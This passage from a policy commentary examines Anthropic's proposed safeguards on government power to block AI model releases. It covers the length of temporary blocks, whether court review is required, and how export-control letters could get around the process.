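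The official could still claim that a catastrophe was imminent. For such cases Anthropic would allow a temporary block that ends after "a set period" if no court upholds it, but does not say how long that period should be. The June controls lasted 18 days, so if Congress chose 30 days, an official could do as much damage before any judge ruled as Lutnick's letter did. A limit of two or three days would leave much less time to extract promises.

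Anthropic also presents its safeguards as options that legislators can "mix and match," so Congress could adopt the power to block without the requirement that the agency go to court. The Senate draft, as Stan describes it, would leave it to the company to sue.

Even with the full set of safeguards, an official could bypass the evaluator and the judge by sending an export letter. To prevent this, Congress would have to bar the Commerce Department from using export controls to block a model's release on grounds that the new law already covered.
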